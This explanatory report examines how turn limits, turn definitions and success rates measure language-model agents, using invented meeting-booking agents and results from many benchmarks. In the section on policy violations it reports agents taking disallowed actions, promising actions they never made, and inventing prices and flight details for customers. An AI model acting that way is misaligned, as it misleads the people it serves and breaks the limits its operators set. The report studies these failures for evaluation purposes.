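# Turn budgets and wasted actions as measures of language-model agents: what a success rate hides when an agent runs out of turns asking questions

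## How interactive agents are tested and what counts as a turn

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses each action and ordinary software carries it out. The model can write a message to a person or make a tool call, which is a structured command that, for example, searches a database, runs code or changes a calendar. To compare agents, researchers run them on a fixed set of tasks, stop any attempt that goes on too long, and report the share of tasks that ended correctly.

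A success rate treats different failures alike. An agent that books the wrong meeting scores zero, and so does an agent that is still asking who should attend when it reaches the turn limit. Telling these failures apart requires knowing how a test runs, what ends it, and what counts toward the limit.

### One episode, from request to score

Suppose a user writes to an office assistant, "Please book the budget review." The assistant can read calendars and create events. The message leaves out the date, length and attendees, so any booking made now would be right only by luck. This request is underspecified, meaning it omits something the agent needs to act correctly.

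The assistant asks which day suits the user, who replies Thursday, as early as possible. It then asks how long the meeting should last and who should come, and the user answers 45 minutes, with Priya and Tom. Both of the assistant's messages are clarifying questions. The assistant then looks up the two calendars, finds that everyone is free at ten, creates the event and confirms the booking to the user. The lookups only gather information. Creating the event is an execution, an action meant to carry out the task.

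An episode is the whole attempt, from the user's request to the agent's final action or the turn limit, whichever comes first. A checker, usually a short program, then compares the calendar with the correct one and scores the episode 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The success rate over N episodes is the average score, (r₁ + … + r_N)/N.

Most tests of this kind use a simulated user, because having people play the user in thousands of episodes would be slow and expensive. The simulated user is a language model or script that plays the person making the request. It has private instructions (here the day, the length and the two names) and reveals them during the conversation.

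### τ-bench, the model for later tests

Many current tests descend from *τ-bench* ("tau-bench", for tool, agent and user; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which simulates two customer-service desks, a shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. Each desk has a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a written policy the agent must follow. GPT-4 plays the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can make only either the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. The agent can learn this only by talking to her, and she cannot see its tool calls. The episode ends when the simulated customer sends a stop signal.

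The score is a product, r = r_action × r_output. r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the single correct one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required facts, in this case the strings "54.04" and "41.64". An agent may phrase things as it likes and look up as much as it likes, since neither changes the database. This scoring requires every task to have exactly one right outcome, so the designers ran a GPT-4 agent on each task and rewrote the customer's instructions until they saw no ambiguity left. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could score 1 and still break the policy, for example by issuing the return without asking for the customer's confirmation.

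*τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page of Princeton's HAL leaderboard, reports that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies. Small differences between agents' scores on the airline set therefore mean very little.

The simulated user is the other weak point. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extended the design by giving the customer tools too. In its telecom tasks, the agent has to talk a customer through steps such as switching off airplane mode on a mock phone. Annotators who read sample conversations found mistakes by the simulated user in 47% of the airline conversations, 40% of the retail ones and 16% of the telecom ones. These mistakes made the task impossible in 13%, 12% and 6% of the conversations, respectively.

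Newer models have not removed the problem. In an experiment reported in *UserProxyBench* (2026), the same GPT-5.5 agent's mean score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 when only the model playing the user changed. The simulated users' most common fault was premature disclosure, where the user gives away information before the agent has asked for it. This changed the pass rate by only about four percentage points, but it is a more serious fault in studies of clarifying questions, because a user who volunteers the date, the length and the attendees leaves the agent nothing to ask.

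Some tests control the missing information directly. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026) starts with computational science requests that contain up to ten deliberately planted ambiguities or inconsistencies. The agent may ask one question per turn, and the simulated user answers only from a hidden specification. The agent must produce the complete specification but doesn't have to run anything.

### Why tests set limits, and what happens at the limit

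The turn budget, also called the turn limit or cap, is the maximum number of turns allowed in an episode. One reason to set a limit is that agents get stuck. *Setting Limits*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, warns of models that keep attempting a task with "no realistic prospect of completing it", and of commands that hang indefinitely.

Cost is another reason. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a version of τ²-bench for that same software, carries a warning that one run of the airline tasks with a small model, GPT-5 nano, might use 60.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or about 1.2 million per task. About 96% of these are input, because the model rereads the conversation every time it acts. If the opening instructions take p tokens and each turn adds c more, the model reads np + cn(n − 1)/2 tokens over n turns. The second term grows with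 the square of n, so an agent that takes twice as many turns can cost well over twice as much. Providers charge less for text they have cached, which lowers the bill, but the number of tokens read still grows in the same way.

Limits also keep comparisons fair, since an agent with 200 turns has more chances to recover from an error than one with 20. Unlike most papers, SCICONVBENCH gives a derivation for its limit of 11 turns. Each task has at most ten planted problems and the agent can ask one question per turn, so 11 turns are enough to raise every problem and then deliver the answer.

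An agent that runs out of turns usually scores zero. In the AI Security Institute's software, an episode that hits a limit still goes to the checker, which nearly always marks it incorrect. The meeting assistant's test needs no special rule, because an assistant that is still asking questions has not changed the calendar and so fails. In SCICONVBENCH, however, the agent must submit its final specification at the limit, so it can still earn credit for what it has learned.

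*Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a set of simulated laboratories for testing scientific discovery, is harsher and separates two budgets that other benchmarks merge. In one illustrative task, the agent has five pooled tests and eight turns to find a single contaminated sample among 32. Five tests are just enough if each one halves the candidates, since 2⁵ = 32. A malformed reply uses up a turn but not a test, and a sixth test ends the episode with a score of zero.

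### How far the limits differ

Current caps range from fewer than ten to several hundred. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) sets a budget of 8 steps for calendar, email and file tasks much like the meeting example. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), a study of agents that reuse lessons from earlier attempts, uses five benchmarks with five different caps. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) is at the high end. It is the technical report on a 314-billion-parameter model that scored 94.7% on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench. GPT-4.1 scored 34% on those tasks in 2025.

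| Test | Cap | What uses up one unit | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks (*Do I Need the Cloud?*) | 8 | A step ending in a tool call | |
| PlanCraft, a crafting game (*Don't Just Trust Your Memory*) | 30 | A tool call | |
| τ-bench (Yao and colleagues) | 30 | A tool call or a message to the user | |
| AppWorld, simulated phone apps (*Don't Just Trust Your Memory*) | 50 | A tool call | |
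| τ²-bench telecom (Motif Technologies) | 100 | A step | |
| τ³-bench retail (*Don't Just Trust Your Memory*) | 200 | A turn by the agent, the user or a tool | |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks (Motif Technologies) | 250 | One cycle of observing and planning | Two hours, or the task's own limit if longer |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair (Motif Technologies) | 250 | A step of up to 16,000 tokens | Four hours |

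The numbers are hard to compare directly. The limit of 200 for τ³-bench includes replies from the user or a tool. Each agent move brings back one reply, so the limit allows about 100 agent moves. Motif Technologies' report also calls each observe-and-plan cycle in Terminal-Bench an "episode", which elsewhere means the whole attempt.

Some caps reset during the conversation. *Think Before You Act* (2026) follows the rules of BFCL, a function-calling benchmark that allows up to 20 steps for each user message. *ToolTurns* (2026) lets the agent exchange up to 15 messages with its tools before it must answer, and the count restarts when the agent asks the user a question. Under such a rule, asking a question can allow the agent more tool calls, whereas in τ-bench it uses up part of the agent's budget.

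*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) limited clock time as well as turns. It tested whether personal assistants improve with experience, using several agent frameworks (the software that wraps around a model and runs its loop). The task files set an outer limit of 25 turns. Within each turn, the framework runs its own loop, which can take up to 50 iterations in Hermes and 30 in nanobot. Most frameworks also had to finish within 300 seconds. Agent-Zero, which splits work among sub-agents and so makes many more model calls, got 1,200 seconds, because at 300 a noticeable fraction of its runs timed out before completing a single task. An episode that timed out or crashed scored zero, with no second attempt.

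A time limit also counts delays from the provider's servers against the agent. With Hermes, Kimi K2.6 took an average of 258 seconds per episode, which Xue and colleagues attribute to slow responses from the provider, while Claude Opus 4.6 took 27. Kimi K2.6 had an average of 42 seconds to spare, and neither of its figures measures how many moves it needed. Token limits penalise long-winded reasoning, which can use up the budget within a few turns.

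A message limit does not always affect an agent's score. Inspect Evals compares GPT-5 with no message limit against leaderboard scores obtained under a limit of 100 messages. The unlimited runs scored 82.5% on retail, 58.0% on airline and 93.9% on telecom, compared with 81.6%, 62.5% and 95.8% on the leaderboard. All three differences are smaller than the standard error of the unlimited run, so there is no sign that the 100-message limit lowered GPT-5's scores, though a limit of ten almost certainly would.

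### One log, several turn counts

We can use the meeting episode to test what "turn" means by assuming that the assistant sent both calendar lookups in one response.

| What is counted | Meeting episode |
|---|---|
| Simulated working days | 1 |
| Rounds of tool calls, with parallel calls as one | 2 |
| Tool calls | 3 |
| Stretches of work that end in a message to the user | 3 |
| Model responses | 5 |
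| Agent moves (each message to the user, each tool call) | 6 |
| All messages, from user, model and tools | 11 |
| User messages, agent messages, tool calls and tool outputs, each separately | 12 |

Every row in the table has a published precedent. *ClawMark* (2026), a test of office agents over several days, defines a turn as one working day, however many tool calls it contains. At the other extreme, *User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale* (2026) counts user utterances, assistant responses and tool traffic toward its turn total. The AI Security Institute's software has separate limits for model responses, which it calls turns, and for messages of all kinds.

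Batching alone makes turn counts considerably lower than tool-call counts. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) gives reference solutions for 145 tasks that average 4.92 tool calls but only 3.32 steps, because parallel calls share a step. Models also differ in how much they batch, so there is no fixed rate for converting turns to tool calls. In *E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step tool use, Seed-2.1-Pro averaged 1.80 tool calls per turn, while some other models averaged four or more. At those rates, a cap of 100 model responses would allow Seed-2.1-Pro about 180 tool calls and those other models at least 400. Message formats can have the opposite effect, increasing the number of turns needed for each action. *TimeMachine-bench* (2026), a test of software migration, counts calls to the model, and its Llama models needed two such calls for each observation because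 they could not put their reasoning and a tool command in the same message.

Whether a turn means a model response or a single agent move can decide whether an agent passes. The meeting assistant asks two questions, looks up both calendars in one response and then creates the event, so it passes under a cap of four model responses. Under a cap of four agent moves, each calendar lookup counts separately, and the assistant runs out of turns before it can create the event.

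From here on, a turn is one agent move, either a message to the user or a tool call, which is also how Yao and colleagues counted in τ-bench. User replies and tool outputs do not count, and tool calls sent together count separately. The meeting therefore took six turns: two questions, two lookups, one execution and one confirmation. This count ignores the time an agent saves by sending calls together. But because a question, a lookup and a booking each count as one turn, the total can be broken down by type of action. Figures from studies that use another unit are reported in that unit.

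## What a success rate leaves out

The case for reporting more than a success rate rests on three premises: success is a yes-or-no summary of how an episode ended, agents can reach the same ending through different actions, and those actions take different numbers of turns and need different fixes when they fail. If these premises hold, two agents can have the same success rate even though one is the better choice or each needs a different fix, and the rate alone won't show it.

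### Two invented agents with the same score

Suppose we test two fictional meeting assistants on the same 100 booking requests, with a limit of 8 turns per request. Both end up booking the right meeting for 60 requests, so both have a 60% success rate. Agent A gathers information before it books. Its successes take 5 turns on average, and on the other 40 requests it reaches turn 8 without attempting a booking. Agent B books early. Its successes take 3 turns on average, but along the way it makes and corrects 30 wrong bookings. It ends the other 40 requests at turn 3 with a wrong booking still in the calendar.

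| Invented example, 100 episodes each | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 60 | 60 |
| Average turns in a success | 5 | 3 |
| Turns in a failure | 8 | 3 |
| Total turns | 620 | 300 |
| Episodes that hit the limit | 40 | 0 |
| Wrong bookings, later corrected | 0 | 30 |
| Wrong bookings left in place | 0 | 40 |

Both agents score 60%. A developer who knew only that might raise the turn limit for both. That would not fix Agent B's failures, because B stopped by itself with five turns left. B needs to check the details before it books. A higher limit might help Agent A if it was about to book when it ran out of turns. But if it spent most of its turns asking the user questions, a pattern called clarification exhaustion in this report, it might use the extra turns to ask more.

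Which agent to choose depends on how much harm a wrong booking does. Suppose each wrong booking is as bad as w extra turns, whether or not the agent corrects it. Agent A's total is then 620 turns and Agent B's is 300 + 70w, so B's total is lower as long as w is below 320/70, or about 4.6. B is probably the better choice if its bookings are drafts that nobody else can see, but A probably is if every booking sends invitations to a dozen people.

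### Is success only a summary of the ending?

Some scoring rules keep more information than τ-bench's. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, recommends partial credit, so that a support agent that verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund scores higher than one that fails immediately. Partial credit might separate our two assistants, because Agent A has collected some of the details, but it wouldn't count A's turns or B's wrong bookings.

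Liu (2026), in *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, formalizes the argument with three numbers for each test: Q, the completion rate; C_R, the number of tool calls that retrieve information; and C_E, the number that carry out the task. Reporting only Q leaves out the other two, so conditions with very different call counts can have the same Q. This is true by definition, as it would be of any single number. How much the call counts actually vary between conditions with the same Q is an open question.

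In Liu's experiment, the agent had 24 turns to finish ten planning tasks with hidden constraints. A turn was one model response with any number of tool calls. In one condition, the software deleted older parts of the conversation, keeping about a fifth of it. GPT-5.5 completed 80% of the tasks with the full history and 85% with the shortened one, but its retrieval calls rose from 21.0 to 63.9 per run as it looked up facts again. The true completion rates may differ, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from a 6-point fall to a 21-point rise, but the increase in retrieval is much clearer.

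The measured effect also depends on what counts as a turn. With DeepSeek's model, the same deletion raised tool calls from 39.5 to 71.4 per run but model responses only from 22.9 to 23.1, so counting turns as model responses would have missed nearly all of the extra work. The effect varies with the environment too. Liu found no surge in retrieval in ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent can look at things again.

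### Different routes to the same score

Web agents, which use websites by clicking and typing, show how two differences can cancel out in a success rate. For *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) built ten working imitations of real websites, with 1,800 tasks such as finding a particular message and reacting to it. Each site runs on an explicit model of its state, so the software can log what every click achieved, such as opening an item's page or applying a filter. Every task has exactly one correct target. Many also have decoys that look right in a list of results, and the agent can tell they are wrong only by opening their pages.

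Success in these logs has two parts, exploration and execution. Exploration succeeds if the last item the agent opened before its first final action was the right one. Execution success is the share of episodes with successful exploration that then ended correctly.

| Agent | Success | Exploration | Execution | Interface steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% | 18.9 |
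| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% | 28.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% | 35.0 |

UI-TARS found the right item 5.9 percentage points more often than GUI-Owl, but was 4.7 points worse at finishing the task after finding it. The success rate is roughly the product of these two rates, so the two agents succeeded almost equally often. Differences in effort were larger, with UI-TARS taking almost twice as many steps as Fara for nearly the same success rate.

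Chung and colleagues also compared failed and successful runs of the same task, starting from the last state they had in common. Sometimes the successful run took its final action at that point while the failed run continued, and sometimes the reverse happened. These pairs are the closest real counterparts to Agent A and Agent B. When OpenAI's agent continued after it should have finished, it spent 64% of its extra actions inspecting items and 32% searching, whereas GUI-Owl and Fara spent 48% of theirs moving between pages. Agents that finished too early had most often skipped inspecting items or navigating to other pages. These tasks have complete instructions and no user to question, so the results concern gathering information in general, not clarifying questions in particular.

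Successful runs also differ in quality. In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied OpenHands, a software-engineering agent, running on eight models. For each of 47 repair tasks, they merged several passing runs into a map of known working solutions. They scored each run on how closely it followed the map, leaving that run out of the map it was compared with, and on how sensibly it moved from reading code to editing and testing it. Of 1,136 passing runs, they classed 229 as ideal, 785 as solid and 122 (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes". The share of lucky passes ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

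The 10.7% needs some unpacking, because it covers several kinds of run:

| Type of lucky pass | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated trial and error until something worked | 42 |
| Partial fix that passed because the tests had gaps | 41 |
| Short fix that the agent never tested | 19 |
| Unusual but valid solution | 15 |
| Very long, unfocused exploration | 5 |

Only the 47 trial-and-error and unfocused runs, about 4% of passes, clearly resemble the wasted work in our example. The partial fixes are a different problem, because the result was incomplete and the tests missed it. The 15 valid solutions arguably shouldn't be on the list. The total also depends on a cutoff that Sahoo and colleagues chose using pilot data. Still, some passing runs wasted many steps. When lucky runs contained blind retries, each instance wasted 11.4 steps on average, compared with 2.7 in ideal runs.

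### Failures that need different repairs

In *Benchmarking Physical Agency*, Zhou, Li and Wang (2026) tested eight vision-language models (models that take in images as well as text) on WorldLeague, a set of 60 simulated robot tasks. Each model attempted every task once, directing a robot by choosing commands such as moving an arm or releasing an object. An episode ended when the model declared itself finished or used up its budget, which ranged from 10 to 342 decisions depending on the task. The log records which of these ended the episode. Success meant meeting every goal without breaking a constraint.

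| How the episode ended | Episodes | Success | Some credit, no success | No credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model declared it finished | 279 | 41 | 42 | 196 |
| Budget ran out | 201 | 0 | 31 | 170 |

Two of the models, Kimi-K3.1-Pro and Qwen3.8-27B, each succeeded on 2 of the 60 tasks. Kimi ran out of budget in 51 episodes and Qwen in only 4. But Qwen had used a median of 94% of its budget by the time it wrongly declared itself finished, so this is not another case like Agent A and Agent B, where one was too slow and the other too quick to stop. Qwen's most obvious problem was producing commands the robot software could accept, since 3,127 of its 4,440 decisions contained no valid command.

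Gemini-Decision-1 is a better example of stopping early. It declared 55 episodes finished but succeeded only once, and its unsuccessful declarations came after a median of 19% of the budget. It could repeat a command up to eight times in one decision, so its decisions aren't directly comparable with Kimi's. Knowing how an episode ended narrows down the possible causes, but identifying the cause still requires reading the log.

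A larger budget would probably not have helped in most of the WorldLeague episodes that ran out of turns, since 170 of the 201 had earned no credit. It did help in an experiment described in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), in which Kimi K3 worked on five software-repair tasks from descriptions of varying detail. A limit of 60 turns cut off 112 runs, and 108 of them succeeded when rerun with a limit of 120. Most of the runs cut off had sparse descriptions, which take more turns, so the lower limit would have made those descriptions look worse than they were. The tasks were easy, with solve rates between 86% and 99.8%, and extra turns are most likely to help on tasks the agent can already do.

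In *EngiWorld* (2026), a test of agents in professional engineering software, failed runs took 1.7 to 4.0 times as many turns as successful ones in all but one type of task. Agents rarely declared failure when they were making no progress, which suggests they could save turns by recognising when they are stuck and stopping sooner. Agents also differ widely in how often they run out of time. In *ClawBench* (2026), which tests everyday online tasks, 5.2% of Qwen 3.5's runs reached the 30-minute limit without passing, compared with 48.4% of GLM-5's.

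An agent can pass τ-bench while breaking the policy it was given, so even a success may need repair. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) used GPT-5 to judge transcripts from three models. They found a violation, such as a disallowed action or a false statement to the customer, in 27% to 78% of successes, depending on the model. Mistral-Large-3 succeeded on 68% of the retail tasks and Kimi-K2-Thinking on 61%, but Kimi led by 27% to 16% when only successes without violations counted.

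The violations call for different safeguards. GPT-5 sometimes promised an action after the customer had confirmed it but never made the tool call, while Mistral made up prices and flight details. One weakness is that GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 flagged successes on the airline tasks by hand and agreed with the judge on about 94% of them, though checking flagged cases can't reveal violations that the judge missed.

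### The objection that users care only about results

People who ask for a meeting want the meeting, and most of them will never read the agent's log. If two assistants both book it correctly, how they did it may not matter. Anthropic's guide also gives a practical reason to judge only the result. Tests that require particular steps in a particular order tend to break, because agents find valid approaches that the designers didn't expect. Anthropic therefore advises that it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". The 15 valid solutions that Sahoo and colleagues classed as lucky show how easily a judgement about the path can be wrong.

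This is a good argument against prescribing a path, but it doesn't show that users are indifferent to turns and wrong actions, which are also results for them. Every question takes some of the user's time. A wrong booking may send Priya and Tom an invitation that someone has to withdraw, even if the final calendar is perfect. A test can count turns and wrong actions without requiring a particular sequence of steps. Anthropic's own example of a test for a refund agent is similar. It checks that the refund went through, sets a maximum of ten turns, and records the number of turns, tool calls and tokens.

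In *RideWay*, Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied how people weigh extra tool calls against extra messages to the user. They collected runs by 24 models on 58 Chinese-language ride-booking tasks, then showed annotators pairs of successful transcripts for the same task, without model names or counts, and asked which was more efficient. The analysis counted tool calls and messages separately and included only the excess over what human agents had needed. Annotators penalized an extra message about twice as much as an extra tool call (90% interval 1.4 to 3.0 times).

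On new tasks, the fitted weights predicted the annotators' choice in 90.6% of pairs where the number of messages differed. Where only the tool calls differed, the weights did no better than chance. One reason is that an extra tool call may be a useful check, such as looking up the travel time to a pickup point before booking.

This only partly supports the reply. The annotators were interns and employees reading conversations with a simulated user, rather than passengers waiting for a car, and one person provided most of the labels. They were asked about efficiency, so their answers can't show how much a passenger would care about it compared with, say, price. Small differences were also hard to predict, and the weights got only 7 of 12 pairs right when the two runs differed by one to three excess messages.

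Money and waiting time are easier to measure. On the scientific coding tasks of *ScienceIDE* (2026), Anthropic's Fable succeeded 67.1% of the time at an estimated $7.90 per task, and OpenAI's Astra 63.1% of the time at $3.56. After ten minutes Astra had solved 49.6% of the tasks and Fable 25.9%, and Fable overtook it at about the 31st minute. Someone waiting for the answer might reasonably pick Astra, though Fable might be preferable for a job left to run overnight.

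An agent that takes few turns can still use many tokens. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 used more tokens than any other agent but took among the fewest turns, because it performed several actions in each one. Turns matter more when a person is waiting, since each adds a delay, while tokens matter more to whoever pays the bill.

### When the success rate is enough

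A success rate is enough when failed attempts and extra turns hardly matter and the only question is whether the agent can do the task. This is the case for an agent that writes code overnight in an isolated copy of a project, provided the tests are strong enough to reject bad patches. Anthropic suggests pass@k for such cases, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time on a given task has a pass@3 of 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, if its attempts are independent. Pass@k is less suitable for a meeting assistant, because every wrong attempt affects a real calendar.

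The success rate can also be enough if the checker counts harmful actions as failures. Suppose the meeting test gave zero to any episode that contained a wrong booking, even a corrected one. If Agent B's 30 corrected bookings fell in 30 different episodes, its success rate would drop to 30%, while Agent A's would stay at 60%. The designer would have to decide in advance that a wrong booking is never acceptable, which seems right for surgery schedules but too strict for a draft calendar.

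Sometimes success rate alone leads to the same choice as the other measures. In tests by Chung and colleagues, Claude's web agent succeeded on 85.3% of tasks in 14.3 steps, against 37.1% in 35.0 steps for UI-TARS, so a buyer who looked only at success would also have picked the agent that took fewer steps. Success rate is a less dependable guide to efficiency among strong agents. Across all 24 models in RideWay, success and efficiency were closely correlated (0.79), partly because failures count as zero in the efficiency score. Among the 12 most efficient models, the correlation was −0.16 (90% interval −0.66 to 0.42), and the model with the highest success rate overall, 87.4%, ranked tenth for efficiency.

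## Measuring the turns an agent uses

An agent's average number of turns depends on which episodes are included. Suppose episode i of N takes tᵢ turns and scores rᵢ (1 or 0), and its task needs at least mᵢ turns.

To apply these statistics to Agents A and B, the invented meeting assistants with a limit of 8 turns, suppose that two turns are enough for every request, one to create the right event and one to confirm it. Suppose also that A's 60 successes took 3 turns in 5 episodes, 4 in 15, 5 in 20, 6 in 15 and 7 in 5, and that B's took 2, 3 and 4 turns in 20 episodes each.

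| Statistic | Formula | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean turns, all episodes | Σtᵢ / N | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| Mean turns, successes only | Σrᵢtᵢ / Σrᵢ | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Median turns, all episodes | Middle value of the tᵢ | 6 | 3 |
| Share cut off at the limit | Cut-off episodes / N | 40% | 0% |
| Turns relative to the fewest possible, successes only | Mean of tᵢ / mᵢ | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Averaged over successful runs only, Agent A takes two more turns than Agent B. That figure leaves out 40 users who went through eight turns without getting a meeting, and including them widens the gap to 3.2 turns. The success-only mean can also improve as an agent gets worse. If the limit were 5 turns and A behaved the same way, it would succeed only 40 times, but its mean over successes would fall from 5.0 to about 4.4.

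Evaluators should state whether the percentage of episodes cut off by the turn limit is out of all episodes or only failed ones. For Agent A, it is 40% of all episodes but 100% of failures. In *DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work across several devices, agents used up the budget in 41.7% of failed runs overall and wrongly declared the task complete in the other 58.3%. Qwen3.7-Plus ran out of budget in 61.9% of its failed runs.

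An agent can reach a limit and still succeed. In the Terminal-Bench results analysed in *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), 11.8% of the timed-out trials that the checker graded passed. A log should therefore record separately whether an episode reached the limit and whether it succeeded.

### Averages over successes only

Agents that solve fewer tasks often solve mainly the easy ones, which tend to be short, so averaging steps over only the solved tasks can make a weaker agent look more efficient. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *M-Plan* when they compared memory systems for agents. On a set of planning puzzles, with the same underlying model, a system called HiPlan solved 22.2% of the tasks and M-Plan solved 52.8%. HiPlan averaged fewer steps than M-Plan on the tasks it solved (13.5 against 15.4) but more over all tasks (26.3 against 22.3).

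Liu and colleagues therefore divide the success-only mean by the success rate, which gives 60.7 for HiPlan and 29.2 for M-Plan. This assumes that failures take as many turns as successes on average. For Agent A, it gives 5/0.6, or 8.3 turns per success. Dividing all the turns by the number of successes avoids the assumption and gives 10.3 for Agent A (620 turns for 60 successes) and 5.0 for Agent B.

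If the average includes failures, an agent can lower it by failing quickly. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, most failures are wrong purchases in the first few steps, so Liu and colleagues don't use the mean over all tasks there. If Agent B abandoned its 40 failed requests at turn 1 instead of turn 3, its mean over all episodes would drop from 3.0 to 2.2 without helping any user. *EMPIRIC* (2026), a study of robot planning, gives the same caution about its step counts, since a failed run can end early.

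A simple remedy is to report successes and failures separately. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT-BENCH*, took 350 tasks that at least two of three reference models could solve and planted faults in the requests, such as a missing detail, a false assumption or ambiguous wording. The agent could then question a simulated user. Their efficiency measure, Average Interaction Rounds, includes successful tasks only:

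AIR = (total rounds in successful tasks) / (number of successful tasks)

They define a round as an exchange between agent and user. But agents averaged 4.84 rounds even on the original, complete requests for database and operating-system tasks, so the count probably includes some ordinary work as well. On those tasks, the averages across seven models were:

| Request | Rounds in successes | Rounds in failures |
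|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.84 | 5.80 |
| Unclear intention | 5.78 | 5.98 |
| Ambiguous wording | 5.36 | 6.05 |
| Missing or wrong detail | 5.65 | 5.92 |
| False assumption | 5.85 | 6.13 |

Bao and colleagues compare the first two rows and conclude that agents need extra rounds to recover from a fault. The increase of about one round may understate how many they need. Average success fell from 84% on the original requests to under 60% on those with an unclear intention, and the tasks that agents still completed may have been the easier ones.

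Models also differ in how many rounds they use when they fail, which success-only averages leave out. On tasks that call outside services, GPT-5.2 averaged 5.6 to 6.8 rounds when it failed on a faulty request, depending on the fault, and about four when it succeeded. Llama 4 averaged about one round or less when it failed. It succeeded on only 2% to 7% of these requests, so its success-only average for requests with missing details (2.25 rounds) comes from roughly four of the 150 tasks in each trial.

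Leaving out failures can change a graph as well as an average. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) plots the turns that pairs of agents took in a game where one player describes an item and the other has to identify it. The plot has spikes where the agents went back and forth at length before timing out or guessing wrong, and these spikes disappear when failed rounds are excluded.

### What a cut-off episode reveals

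When the limit stops Agent A at turn 8, the log shows only that the agent had not succeeded by then. It might have succeeded at turn 9, at turn 30 or never. Statisticians call such an observation censored. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* (Barenbrug, Godding and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical equivalent, a patient who is still taking a drug at the last check-up. The researcher knows that the treatment lasted at least that long but not when it will end.

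The mean of 6.2 turns counts each of A's cut-off episodes as 8 turns, so it is a lower bound on the mean A would need without a limit. If all 40 of those episodes had succeeded at turn 12, the mean would be 7.8. The median would still be 6, because those episodes are above the median either way. We can determine the median as long as the limit cuts off fewer than half of the episodes. If it cuts off more than half, we know only that the median exceeds 8.

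If few episodes reach the turn limit, counting them at the limit lowers the mean only slightly. *Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (2026) describes an agent that searches its stored memories for up to 20 rounds, each of which may contain several tool calls. The paper reports the mean, median and 90th percentile of rounds used, counting each search that used the whole budget as 20 rounds. Such searches made up at most 4.7% of the total on any of the four benchmarks. Even if they had all needed 40 rounds, the mean would have been less than one round higher.

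A curve of success by turn avoids having to guess how long the cut-off episodes would have taken. For each number of turns b, it gives the share of all episodes that had succeeded by then:

F(b) = (number of episodes with rᵢ = 1 and tᵢ ≤ b) / N

The denominator is always N, so failures stay in the calculation. At the turn limit, the curve equals the success rate. *EMPIRIC* uses the same formula but counts steps in a simulated environment instead of turns.

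| Percentage of episodes by turn | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right meeting booked | 0 | 5 | 20 | 40 | 55 | 60 | 60 |
| A: not finished | 100 | 95 | 80 | 60 | 45 | 40 | 40 |
| B: right meeting booked | 20 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B: ended on a wrong booking | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| B: not finished | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By turn 4, Agent B has booked 60 meetings and Agent A only 20. A catches up at turn 7. The table also shows that with more turns, A's final success rate could be anywhere from 60% to 100%, while B's would stay at 60%.

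### Why a wrong booking is not a censored episode

Both agents have 40 episodes without a success, but treating them all as censored gives badly wrong results for Agent B. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, the usual method for censored data, takes the episodes still running at each turn and finds the share that did not succeed on that turn. It then multiplies these shares together to estimate the share of episodes that have not yet succeeded.

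Suppose an analyst censors B's wrong bookings at turn 3. Of 100 episodes, 20 succeed at turn 2 and another 20 at turn 3. The analyst then removes the 40 wrong bookings, and the remaining 20 episodes all succeed at turn 4. The estimated share of requests that have not succeeded by turn 4 is (80/100) × (60/80) × (0/20) = 0, even though 40% of users have the wrong meeting in their calendar.

The error arises because the method assumes that censored episodes are as likely to succeed later as those still running. Agent B had already ended the episodes with wrong bookings, so they could no longer succeed. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* explains the same problem in studies of joint replacements, where some patients die during the study. A patient who has died cannot need a second operation, so treating deaths as censored overestimates the risk of one. Death is called a competing event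 because it rules out the event being studied.

The correct quantity is the cumulative incidence, which *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* defines as the probability that the event happens by a given time without a competing event happening first. If only the turn limit censors episodes, the cumulative incidence is the "right meeting booked" row of the table.

Crashes and provider outages can censor an episode before it reaches the limit. Kaplan–Meier can handle these if they are unrelated to how the episode was going. Barenbrug and colleagues give an example where this condition fails. Patients who respond poorly to a drug may be more likely to move to another hospital and drop out of the data, which makes the drug look better than it is. Agent tests could have a similar bias if long runs crash more often, because the remaining runs would be shorter than a fair sample.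 The Terminal-Bench analysis in *Benchmarks as Software* left out about 27% of trials because of infrastructure failures.

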